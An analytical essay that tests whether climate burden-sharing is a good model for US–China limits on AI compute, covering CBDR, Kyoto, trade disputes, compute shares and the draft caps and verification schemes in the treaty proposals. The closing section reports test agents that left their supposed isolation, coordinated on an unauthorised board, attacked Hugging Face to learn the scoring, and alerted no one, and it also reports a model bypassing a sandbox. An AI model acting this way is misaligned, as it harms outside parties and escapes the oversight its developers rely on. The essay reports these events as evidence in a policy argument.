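# Climate burden-sharing and AI compute caps in US–China relations: how far the comparison holds

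## Climate burden-sharing, compute caps and the argument that separates them

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is the work chips do over time, and engineers measure the amount used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A cap can apply to one training run, to a country's total stock of AI chips, or to the growth of either. People who propose caps mostly worry that companies will soon build systems more capable than humans at nearly everything and then lose control of them. The United States and China lead the field by a wide margin, so an effective cap would have to bind both.

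Climate treaties are an obvious model for a compute cap. States have argued since the early 1990s over who should cut greenhouse gas emissions and who should pay, and China has been central to that argument, first as a large developing country and later also as the largest emitter. If the model holds, China would probably treat a compute cap roughly as it treated emission limits, accepting a shared duty in principle but insisting that richer countries carry more of it. The opposing view is that a compute cap is closer to arms control, so China's climate record is a poor guide to how it would respond.

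### How climate treaties divide a cost

An externality is a cost or benefit that one party's action imposes on others who have no say in it. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a coal plant in Shanxi or Ohio adds to warming everywhere. A stable climate is a public good because no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others.

A small example shows why public goods are undersupplied. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and cutting a tonne of emissions costs the country that does it $50 but spares every country $20 of damage. The cut brings the world $200 in benefits, but the country that makes it loses $30. More generally, let a cut cost c and bring each of n countries a benefit b. Whenever b < c < nb, all the countries do better if everyone cuts than if nobody does, but each does better still by leaving the cutting to the rest.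 Enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others is called free-riding. A climate treaty has to discourage free-riding and also settle burden-sharing, the division of the cost among states.

The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change set the principle for that division. Under Article 3.1, the parties should protect the climate on the basis of equity and "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead. Diplomats call this principle common but differentiated responsibilities, or CBDR. Every state has a duty to act, but richer states and larger past emitters have a greater duty. Part of the reason, given in the preamble, is that most emissions up to that time had come from developed countries.

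The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle by setting binding numerical emissions targets for developed countries but not for developing countries, including China. Together, the targets amounted to a cut of at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels. According to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, strict targets set by collective negotiation probably discouraged some large polluters, including the United States, from taking part.

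The Paris Agreement of 2015 softened the division between developed and developing countries. Its negotiators kept the CBDR formula and added the words "in the light of different national circumstances". Developed countries should still lead, but every party now writes its own pledge, a "nationally determined contribution", and no rule obliges a state to achieve its pledge. More than 190 parties have joined, but, as Harvard International Review notes, states can pledge little and free-ride, with only political pressure to stop them.

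The three texts differ, but they all deal with how large a share of a burden each state should bear. A country that wins a lighter target carries less of it, and its neighbours still get whatever stability the remaining cuts bring.

### Why compute, and two proposals to limit it

Developers build AI systems out of data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of these for an outsider to see. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for focusing on compute partly because the amount used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It adds that large-scale development takes place in big data centres, which inspectors can monitor more readily than a dataset or an idea. The supply chain strengthens the case, since only a few companies design AI chips (including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China) and only a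 few factories make them (including those of TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China), as Alexander (2026) points out in *Introducing Plan A*.

The weak point of a fixed compute cap is that it limits capability less each year. As algorithms and data improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat of human extinction, have written out a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under American and Chinese leadership with the following rules for training:

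- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model at all.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and coalition authorities monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.

The ceiling is low enough that two 2025 models would have exceeded it several times over. The paper puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing systems, but future developers would have to stay below a limit that those systems already exceed.

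To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is a data-centre chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing capacity; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Rough arithmetic suggests why a threshold of about that size makes sense. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, 16 of them need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone cheating with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore do some training that requires approval, but would need years to reach the prohibited level.

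Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limit. They give the United States and China the initial seats on the council that governs the agreement. The training thresholds are the same for every country, regardless of its wealth or how late it started. Scher and colleagues also count giving up the American lead in AI as a cost of their proposal, and drafters of climate treaties have not had to count a cost of quite that kind.

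The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a scenario running to 2040 that it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan aims to stretch over perhaps a decade a development that might otherwise take a single year.

In the scenario, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. Each declares its computing infrastructure, and, according to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, the whole world halts new training runs while the parties negotiate longer-term rules. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the old ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides may audit. Training then resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise at the same time and rate. Companies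 must disclose their algorithms. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the parties pause frontier development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

The scenario's agreement depends heavily on verification because neither government trusts the other. Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The other 1.5 per cent could be used for a breakout, a secret move past the agreed limit to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. The group calculates that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. If so, the complying state would have a long response window, the time it has to detect a breakout and respond before its position is lost. As a further deterrent, each country would build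 its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so both sides would lose their machines if the agreement collapsed.

Plan A is only partly a compute cap. The halt of 2029 allows no training for a time, but afterwards the total stock of chips keeps growing and the effective limit is on what the models can do. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor from Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, favours a variant that would be a full compute cap, restricting the supply of compute directly while letting algorithms improve. He thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

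Private groups wrote both plans. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. Washington and Beijing have talked about AI intermittently since 2023, but neither government has announced negotiations on a compute cap.

### Who holds the compute, and how far apart the models are

A cap's effect on each side would depend on how much compute that side already has. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, offers the most useful public estimates, though they measure different things. On 27 October 2026 it estimated, in *Geopolitics of AI*, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

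China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent. This count leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

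Smuggling may account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Google held about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a world total of about 20 million and a Chinese share near 10 per cent. This is a rough calculation from uncertain inputs, but it suggests that 10 per cent is a better working figure than 5.

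China will struggle to close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A freeze that held each side at its present level would preserve an American advantage of about seven to one.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chip counts. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, from July 2026, puts the American lead at "perhaps" eight months. Gan also uses six months, but takes the figure from the AI Futures Project as an input to a scenario, so it isn't independent evidence. Six to eight months is a reasonable working range, but these figures are all informed judgments rather than measurements, and the true lead could lie outside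 it.

A near-peer is a rival close enough in capability that modest changes could alter who is ahead. China's models make it a near-peer, though it would hardly qualify on chips alone. It is some months behind and has far less hardware, which fits the usual description of the United States as the leader in AI and China as the follower.

### The argument

In a passage quoted by Harvard International Review, the United Nations likens AI governance to climate policy, in which "the costs of transition, mitigation or adaptation do not fall evenly" and poorer countries need help. The passage concerns assistance to countries short of resources, whereas a compute cap would restrict the two countries with the most. Most experts who draw the comparison want an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, rather than a treaty with limits.

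Writers who prefer a different comparison are easier to find than writers who reject the climate one outright. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, looks for lessons in nuclear arms control, and the essay *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as fundamentally an arms control deal. Gan uses both comparisons, citing the Paris Agreement and the Soviet-American arms treaties as proof that rivals can agree. An article in Harvard International Review presents the climate example as hopeful but acknowledges that China and the United States may be less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate.

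The case for treating the two as different in kind runs as follows:

1. Climate treaties divide the cost of a common problem.
2. Compute caps ration an advantage, because compute is a source of economic and military strength and a cap determines how much of it each side may have.
3. Near-peer rivals judge such rationing by relative gains. A state's absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement; its relative gain is how that compares with what its rival gets.
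4. So developmental equity explains China's stance on AI limits less well than security and relative power do.

The conclusion contrasts two ways of presenting an AI limit. The developmental-equity framing treats it as a question of fairness to less developed countries and their right to develop, while the relative-power framing treats it as a question of national security and who ends up stronger.

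Supporters of caps already reason partly in relative terms. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A because it shares the fear of losing control of AI, and because it is losing the race and would therefore gain from an enforced tie. The second reason concerns relative gain, but the first concerns a shared danger, which is where the argument for separating compute caps from climate burden-sharing is most open to challenge. If uncontrolled AI endangers everyone, a cap that prevents it provides a public good, as an emissions cut does, while also rationing an advantage. The argument's second premise would then be true but incomplete, and how far the argument could rely on its third premise would depend on how seriously each government took the common danger.

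The last step is also weaker than the word "so" implies. The first three premises describe what kind of bargain a cap is and how rivals generally behave, but the fourth is a claim about one government's motives, which only that government's words and conduct can support. That evidence will often be ambiguous, because China describes itself as a developing country and is also the follower in AI. A rule that leaves latecomers room to catch up is fairer to China and also makes it stronger relative to the United States, so China could demand such a rule for either reason. Cases in which the two motives would lead China to act differently are more informative, such as a concession that would help poorer countries but weaken China's own position, or a limit that China resists even though it would not affect those countries.

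## Climate treaties as a division of common costs

Carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted because the atmosphere mixes it. Winds carry it around a hemisphere within weeks and across the equator in about a year, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. A country that cuts its carbon dioxide emissions therefore shares the benefit with every other country. Soot and sulphur, by contrast, fall to the ground within days or weeks, mostly in the region that produced them, so a country that cuts them keeps most of the benefit.

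Warming is almost proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the rate at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, so cutting emissions by a billion tonnes avoids roughly 0.00045°C, whether the cut comes from Chinese power stations or American ones. The damage from a given rise varies greatly between countries and is worst in hot, poor or low-lying ones, but it does not depend on where the gas was emitted.

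Milinski and Innocenti call the result a social dilemma. In the ten-country example, the country that makes a cut loses $30, while the other nine gain $180 between them. If the nine pay that country any sum between $30 and $180, neither it nor the nine as a group will be worse off than before the cut. (In the earlier notation, the payment has to lie between c − b and (n − 1)b.) A deal is therefore always available, and the dispute is over the size of the payment and who makes it.

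Kyoto's targets show how governments settled that dispute in practice. According to *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance*, developed countries wrote down their own targets in the final hours and handed them to the secretariat without further discussion. Even so, *Burden sharing and global climate negotiations* found a pattern when it used regressions to test the targets against the arguments governments had made during the talks. Rich countries, large emitters, countries expecting fast growth and candidates for EU membership took on the strictest targets, while countries that had cut emissions early got some credit. Kyoto set targets for fewer than forty countries, so the sample is small, but most of these factors are what one would expect if governments were dividing a cost by responsibility and ability to pay.

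### China's case that others should pay first

China applied the same two standards to the whole world, arguing under CBDR that developed countries should act first and help pay for everyone else. In 1995, before the Kyoto talks had properly begun, China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, won the parties' agreement that the new treaty would add no commitments for developing countries.

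In its position paper for the 2009 Copenhagen conference, China argued that developed countries should cut their emissions to at least 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020 and give between 0.5 and 1 per cent of their GDP every year to help developing countries. China offered to reduce its own emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent from 2005 levels, which allowed its total emissions to grow with its economy.

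China has since made concessions on emissions. The wording that softened CBDR in the Paris Agreement came from a joint announcement by China and the United States in November 2014, in which China also said that its emissions would peak around 2030. In September 2025 it promised its first absolute cut in emissions, to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. It has conceded less on finance. When governments agreed in 2024 to raise $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, developed countries took the lead and China's contributions remained voluntary.

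China's present emissions make this position harder to defend. China emitted about half as much carbon dioxide as the United States in 1992 and now emits about two and a half times as much, close to a third of the world total. Its emissions per person, 8 to 9 tonnes a year, are well above the European Union's but below the United States' figure of about 14 tonnes. The United States has still emitted the most since 1850, about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, compared with about 15 per cent for China.

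So the claim still has force against the United States, less against Europe, and none against Bangladesh or Kenya, which could use CBDR to ask China for money. China's growth has changed the share of the cost it can expect to bear, but all these comparisons are still ways of measuring a fair share.

### The Senate and Kyoto

The strongest objection to the first premise is that states also fight over power and trade in climate talks, and that fairness is often the language in which they do it. The American refusal of Kyoto is the classic case. On 25 July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the protocol, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It declared that the United States should not sign a climate agreement in either of two cases:

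- The agreement would oblige developed countries to limit emissions without also setting specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period.
- The agreement would seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so President Clinton could tell from the vote that the Senate would reject one that failed these conditions. Kyoto clearly failed the first. Clinton's government signed it in 1998. Barrett reported that year in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* that Clinton had already said he would not send it to the Senate without "meaningful participation" from key developing countries. He never sent it. In 2001 President Bush rejected the protocol for both of the Senate's reasons, and named China and India among the countries it exempted.

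The American refusal to ratify nearly kept the Kyoto Protocol from taking effect. The protocol needed ratification by countries that together accounted for 55 per cent of industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and Barrett gives the American share as 36 per cent. The remaining 64 per cent left little to spare, so the protocol had to wait until Russia ratified. It came into force in 2005.

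The Senate was concerned about trade from the start. The preamble to its resolution listed "trade disadvantages" among the possible harms of unequal treatment. Staying out of Kyoto did offer an advantage. C2ES (2002), an American climate policy institute, expected that American firms would tend to gain on competitors in countries where Kyoto targets raised energy prices, especially in energy-intensive industries.

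Later trade data fit that expectation. *Kyoto and Trade* compared American imports from 1990 to 2010 across more than 200 industries and found that, once Kyoto was in force, countries with targets exported relatively less to the United States in high-emission industries. The effect was about as large as those of the usual sources of comparative advantage. Countries that accepted targets may have differed from the others in other ways, so the evidence that Kyoto caused the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists.

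Under Byrd–Hagel's second condition, the United States would refuse a treaty that seriously harmed its economy, even if the treaty harmed China's more. A government that cared only about its position relative to China would not have written that condition. The motive for the first condition is less clear. A senator might have backed it out of rivalry with China, to stop factories from moving to countries without limits, or because cuts by rich countries alone would not stop warming.

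### Border charges and clean technology

The argument over trade has since moved from who signs a treaty to what importers pay at the border. The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges imports the carbon price that European producers pay under the EU's emissions market. Renewable Matter's *Transition and international trade* lists the goods CBAM covers from 2026: steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and a European permit costs €75 per tonne of emissions, the importer would owe €150 once the charge applies in full, less any carbon price the maker has paid at home. The EU is phasing the charge in until 2034 as it withdraws the free permits it gives its own industry.

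European officials defend CBAM as a way to stop production from moving to countries with weaker rules. China and many developing countries regard it as protectionism that also breaches CBDR, because a steelmaker in a poorer country faces the same carbon price as one in Germany. In November 2024 the head of China's climate delegation, Zhao Yingmin, told S&P Global that China would lobby to put the measure on the agenda of the next year's UN climate conference. Down To Earth's *COP30* reported that the Arab Group, several African countries and a bloc of like-minded developing countries joined China in opposing such measures at that conference, COP30 in Belém, Brazil.

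They got talks on the issue but no ban. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trade's Emergence at International Climate Talks and the Limits on Consensus*, the Belém text restated the principle that climate measures should not be a disguised restriction on trade and set up a dialogue at each of the next three mid-year meetings in Bonn. Third World Network reported that Uruguay repeated the principle on behalf of the Group of 77 and China at the first of these, in June 2026.

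China also has green technology to sell. It makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels, at least three-quarters of its battery cells and about 70 per cent of its electric cars. TerraDaily reported that China was pushing for wider market access for these technologies at Belém. Its competitors have responded to its exports with tariffs. In 2024 the United States raised its duty on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent, and the EU added duties of up to 35 per cent to its existing 10 per cent.

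Unlike the quarrel over Kyoto, this rivalry complicates the ten-country example's assumption that an emission cut costs a country more than it gets back. Where a solar farm is cheaper than a coal plant, that assumption is false and there is no burden to share. China also exports solar panels, so it can gain sales when other countries cut emissions. It therefore has a commercial interest in strict climate policy abroad, alongside its interest in a light target at home.

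### What the research finds

Political scientists have tested whether concern for relative gains holds back climate cooperation. In the ten-country example, a country that cuts alone falls behind each of the others by the full $50 cost of the cut, however large the common benefit is. A state that minds falling behind therefore has an extra reason not to go first.

Grundig (2006), in *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains*, built this concern into models with many states. He modelled goods that no state can be excluded from, such as a stable climate, separately from goods that a state can withhold, such as access to its market. A government can close its market to rivals, but they still benefit when it cuts emissions. The models predicted more cooperation on trade and on protecting the ozone layer than on climate, and Grundig found that pattern in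 the historical record. He concluded that neorealism, which explains international politics by the distribution of power, applies to climate change.

Three cases are few to test a theory on, and the ozone case does not distinguish Grundig's explanation from the ordinary one, which leaves out relative power. The ozone layer is a public good too, so the impossibility of excluding rivals cannot by itself explain why the ozone talks went better. The American government expected the domestic benefits of protecting the ozone layer to be many times the costs (b > c in the earlier notation), and a purely self-interested state would then act whether or not it had rivals. Grundig reviewed other explanations before settling on his own, but the ordinary explanation also predicts that ozone talks would go better than climate talks.

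*The Kyoto Agreement and the pursuit of relative gains* (Vezirgiannidou, 2008) examines the question of relative gains in the case of Kyoto. The Senate's emphasis on China's exemption gives reason to look for such motives there, but the second Byrd–Hagel condition, which concerned serious harm to the US economy, counts against treating them as the whole explanation.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, doubt that relations between states explain much about climate policy. They used quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers to review the evidence that fear of free-riding governs climate policy, and found it weak for such an influential theory. They argue that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and whether or not a treaty restrains free-riders. The EU, for example, opened its carbon market in 2005, four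 years after the United States abandoned Kyoto. In their account, the main conflict is within each country, between those who would lose from climate policy, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain.

As Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) explain in *Comment*, a reply in the same journal, this argument relies on two predictions drawn from theories of collective action: that states will match each other's policies, and that they will do little without a formal agreement. Neither prediction clearly follows from simple free-riding models. In the ten-country example, a country gains $20 from each tonne it cuts whatever the other nine do, so it has no reason to match them. Even without a treaty, it would make any cut that cost less than $20 a tonne. Some unilateral action is therefore consistent with a great deal of free-riding. The useful comparison is between how much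 countries cut and how much they would cut if they took the benefit to others into account.

Aklin and Mildenberger's argument that the conflict lies within countries is still persuasive. West Virginia's coal mines explain Byrd's part in the resolution better than the balance of power does. If domestic conflict drives climate policy, the costs that matter most politically are those that fall on particular industries and regions, and a treaty dividing costs between states can only partly settle who bears them. This changes the first premise but doesn't support the objection from power, because miners and solar firms are also arguing over who pays.

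### After the American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement a second time. Gupta (2026) notes in *As Washington Steps Back, Who Will Carry the World’s Climate Burden?* that it has also announced its withdrawal from the 1992 framework convention. If China judged climate policy mainly by its position relative to the United States, it would have good reason to slow down while its rival paid nothing.

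China announced its 2035 target eight months after President Trump ordered the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. In June 2026 its environment minister, Huang Runqiu, argued that climate cooperation must go on despite the American absence (Pacheco, 2026, *Climate cooperation must go on despite US absence, Chinese minister says*). This is weaker evidence than it seems that China will bear climate costs without the United States, because its target is modest and its exporters profit when other countries decarbonise. At COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, China and Turkey signed a memorandum on renewable energy worth about $15 billion (Daily Sabah, *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*).

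COP31 ended without the overall political agreement that its hosts wanted. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" in the final hours because it lacked a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) instead blame the collapse on the EU's threat to walk out. Writing for Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, they say that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance and on measures such as CBAM.

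Two reports on COP31, held in Antalya, describe a dispute over costs. The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that governments could not agree on a baseline for tripling climate adaptation funding by 2035, which they had promised a year earlier. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that new pledges to the UN's Adaptation Fund totalled about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. The dispute over fossil fuels was also partly about cost, since countries that depend on oil and gas would lose the most from leaving them in the ground. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft decision on cutting emissions.

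### Commercial advantage and the means to coerce

The rivalries are real, so whether the premise holds depends on what the rivals stand to win, which is mostly commercial. Kyoto could have raised energy prices for American firms, CBAM exposes Chinese steelmakers to a charge, and the tariffs on electric cars protect factories in Michigan and Bavaria. A country that loses such a contest loses sales and jobs, but its rival does not gain a means of coercing it.

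Commercial losses can in principle add up to a loss of power, because a larger economy can pay for a larger military. But the effect of a climate target is small. In the 2000s China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year and America's by about 2 per cent. If Kyoto had cost the United States 1 per cent of its GDP, a pessimistic but not absurd figure, the loss would have equalled about six or seven weeks of that growth gap. Relative gains also matter less in a large group than between two states, as Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), and nearly 200 governments take part in climate talks.

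Supply chains are the hard case for treating climate treaties as a division of common costs. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production within weeks. Magnets made from these elements are used in electric cars and wind turbines, and also in missiles and fighter aircraft. China used its position in the industry to put pressure on another state, which is coercion by any ordinary definition. But no climate treaty gave China that position or limits how it may use it. Emissions targets limit how much a country emits, not what it mines or manufactures, so China could meet every climate pledge it has made and still have the same control over the supply of rare earths.

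Climate negotiators have also kept the treaties from limiting military power. At Kyoto, with the Pentagon worried about limits on its operations, the parties agreed to exclude emissions from international shipping and aviation fuel from national totals, along with emissions from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter. They could do this because armed forces produce a small part of the world's emissions, so the treaty could still be effective without them.

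The first premise therefore holds for climate treaties themselves, which divide the cost of cutting emissions and helping poorer countries cope with climate change. It is too simple for climate politics as a whole, because governments also compete for markets and some emissions cuts now pay for themselves. Supply chains, such as those for rare earths, can give one state power over another, but climate treaties have not so far shifted that power.

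## AI compute as a source of national advantage and of common danger

A climate target leaves a country's military and its control over supply chains largely unchanged. The argument's second premise is that a compute cap is different because chips are themselves a source of national strength. Whether that is true depends on what a country can do with more compute and how much of this has already happened.

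### From chips to power

More compute lets a developer train a larger model, use more data or give the model more practice at solving problems, but the returns diminish. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's prediction error falls roughly as the 0.05 power of training compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and seven times cuts it by about 9 per cent. Small falls in error can bring large gains in ability, but the shallow curve helps explain how Chinese developers stay within months of American ones with about a seventh of the hardware.

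The chips that train AI models also run them, so a country with more chips can put more AI systems to work at once. Many of these systems are now agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks independently. Suppose one H100 can run ten agents and each country uses a tenth of its chips to run them. China, with the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, could run 2 million agents, while the United States, with the equivalent of about 14 million, could run 14 million. Even if the models were identical, the United States would have seven times as many agents working as programmers, analysts or hackers. The American government has treated this as a reason for export controls. In April 2025 it banned exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip useful mainly for running models, though it relented that summer, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

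Some of those agents can work on AI, so a lead in compute might speed up AI research. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, a leading developer's model led 26 per cent of the company's internal research and development tasks by August.

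These are companies' own figures, and code is an imperfect measure of progress. If tasks like these had taken up 26 per cent of researchers' time and AI now did them instantly, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. That is a useful gain but far from a runaway process, and Business Standard reports that nobody has yet achieved fully autonomous self-improvement. Experiments also need chips, so a country without enough compute to test its agents' ideas would soon hit another limit.

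States can use the resulting models in espionage and war. Qi Haotian of Peking University describes these uses in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. He says the Chinese and US armed forces already use AI widely at the tactical level, where it can process intelligence faster, make drones more autonomous and shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Both are still exploring how AI could help command larger operations. Qi cautions that military AI has had trouble meeting its users' expectations.

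The evidence is stronger for cyberattack, since AI agents carried out a real one in July 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. The remark shows that a senior Chinese official regards a rival's models as a source of power over China, though a security minister has reasons to stress threats.

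### Whether a lead would last

A much bolder claim is that the first country to reach some threshold, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), will gain a lead that its rivals can never close. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. The Cairo Review objects that the timing and consequences of such a lead are speculative, and that American policy built on the idea ignores what AI could do for medicine or climate science in China.

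A faster pace of research does not by itself make a lead permanent. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and that crossing the threshold triples the speed of research. In the eight months before China crosses it, American developers make as much progress as they would have made in 24 months at the old pace. The gap in capability has then tripled, but China's research has also sped up, so China would still need only eight months to cover it. The lead would last longer if each advance made the next one quicker, or if China had too few chips to speed up as much. The United States could also use its eight months to stop China from catching up.

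Nuclear weapons limit what a country could do with advanced AI. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that AGI would give no country a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. An attacker could not rehearse such a strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other means of delivery. Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion, but it does not rule out theft, sabotage or economic pressure. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's capabilities, and those beliefs may be wrong. A government that expects a permanent American lead will therefore treat compute as decisive even if it is not.

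Even without the bold claim, the premise holds if compute brings an advantage that a rival would mind losing, and the cyber evidence already supports that.

### What different caps ration

A hospital that uses eight H100s to read scans gives its country no leverage over others. Limiting the hospital's compute would restrict medical care. Scher and colleagues' draft avoids this by preserving access to existing, safe AI applications and leaving clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

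The difficulty is that chips can be switched from one use to another. A thousand hospitals with 16 H100s each would have 16,000, which could together perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Working as a single machine, they would reach the draft's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours. Chips scattered across a thousand buildings would be much slower, but the calculation shows why an inspector would care about the total number of chips as well as each owner's purpose.

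Factories are a harder case because industrial output is part of a country's strength, and a plant that uses AI to direct its robots might make refrigerators one year and drones the next. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for instance by building them on distinct hardware. If that worked, a cap could exempt civilian factories. Until then, a limit on factory compute would mostly restrict economic growth, along with some military potential that nobody can measure well.

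A cap on the largest training runs comes much closer to limiting only national advantage. Few hospitals or factories would train a model of that size, so they would lose only the chance to use better models later. For the two leading countries, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would be extremely tight. If all of China's chips could work as one machine, they would reach it in about 17 minutes, and America's would reach it in a little over two. Neither country could then use its remaining hardware to produce a more capable model by training for longer. The cap would not limit the advantage of running more copies of the permitted models, and the United States could still run seven times as many as China.

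A cap on a country's whole stock of chips limits both training and running AI models. It limits economic growth as well as military and economic advantage, because a chip in a hospital counts as much toward the cap as a chip in a cyber command. The relative size of these effects varies by country. Kenya is not competing for leadership in AI, so a cap would hold back its economy and have almost no effect on the balance of power. In China, a cap would hold back the economy and also shift the balance of power. Developmental fairness is therefore a stronger objection to a stock cap than to a cap on the largest training runs.

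### The Hugging Face breach

So far the premise holds with qualifications, but it leaves out why people propose caps. AI may also produce a danger that, like emissions, one country creates and others suffer. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn both that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking or virology could help rogue actors cause a catastrophe.

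The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is the best case to examine. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of about 1,200 agents that it believed it had isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. No agent alerted a researcher, and National Law Review reports that OpenAI noticed only after one of the targets had begun to trace the intrusion.

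This was an externality in the exact sense, because OpenAI ran the test and Hugging Face, which had no say in it, suffered part of the harm. It is weaker evidence of an externality between countries, because both companies are American and no reported harm reached China. But the method was not limited to American targets, and Chinese developers publish their own models on Hugging Face. Chinese models can also escape sandboxes (closed test environments). In August, according to The Straits Times, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed one at Britain's AI Security Institute.

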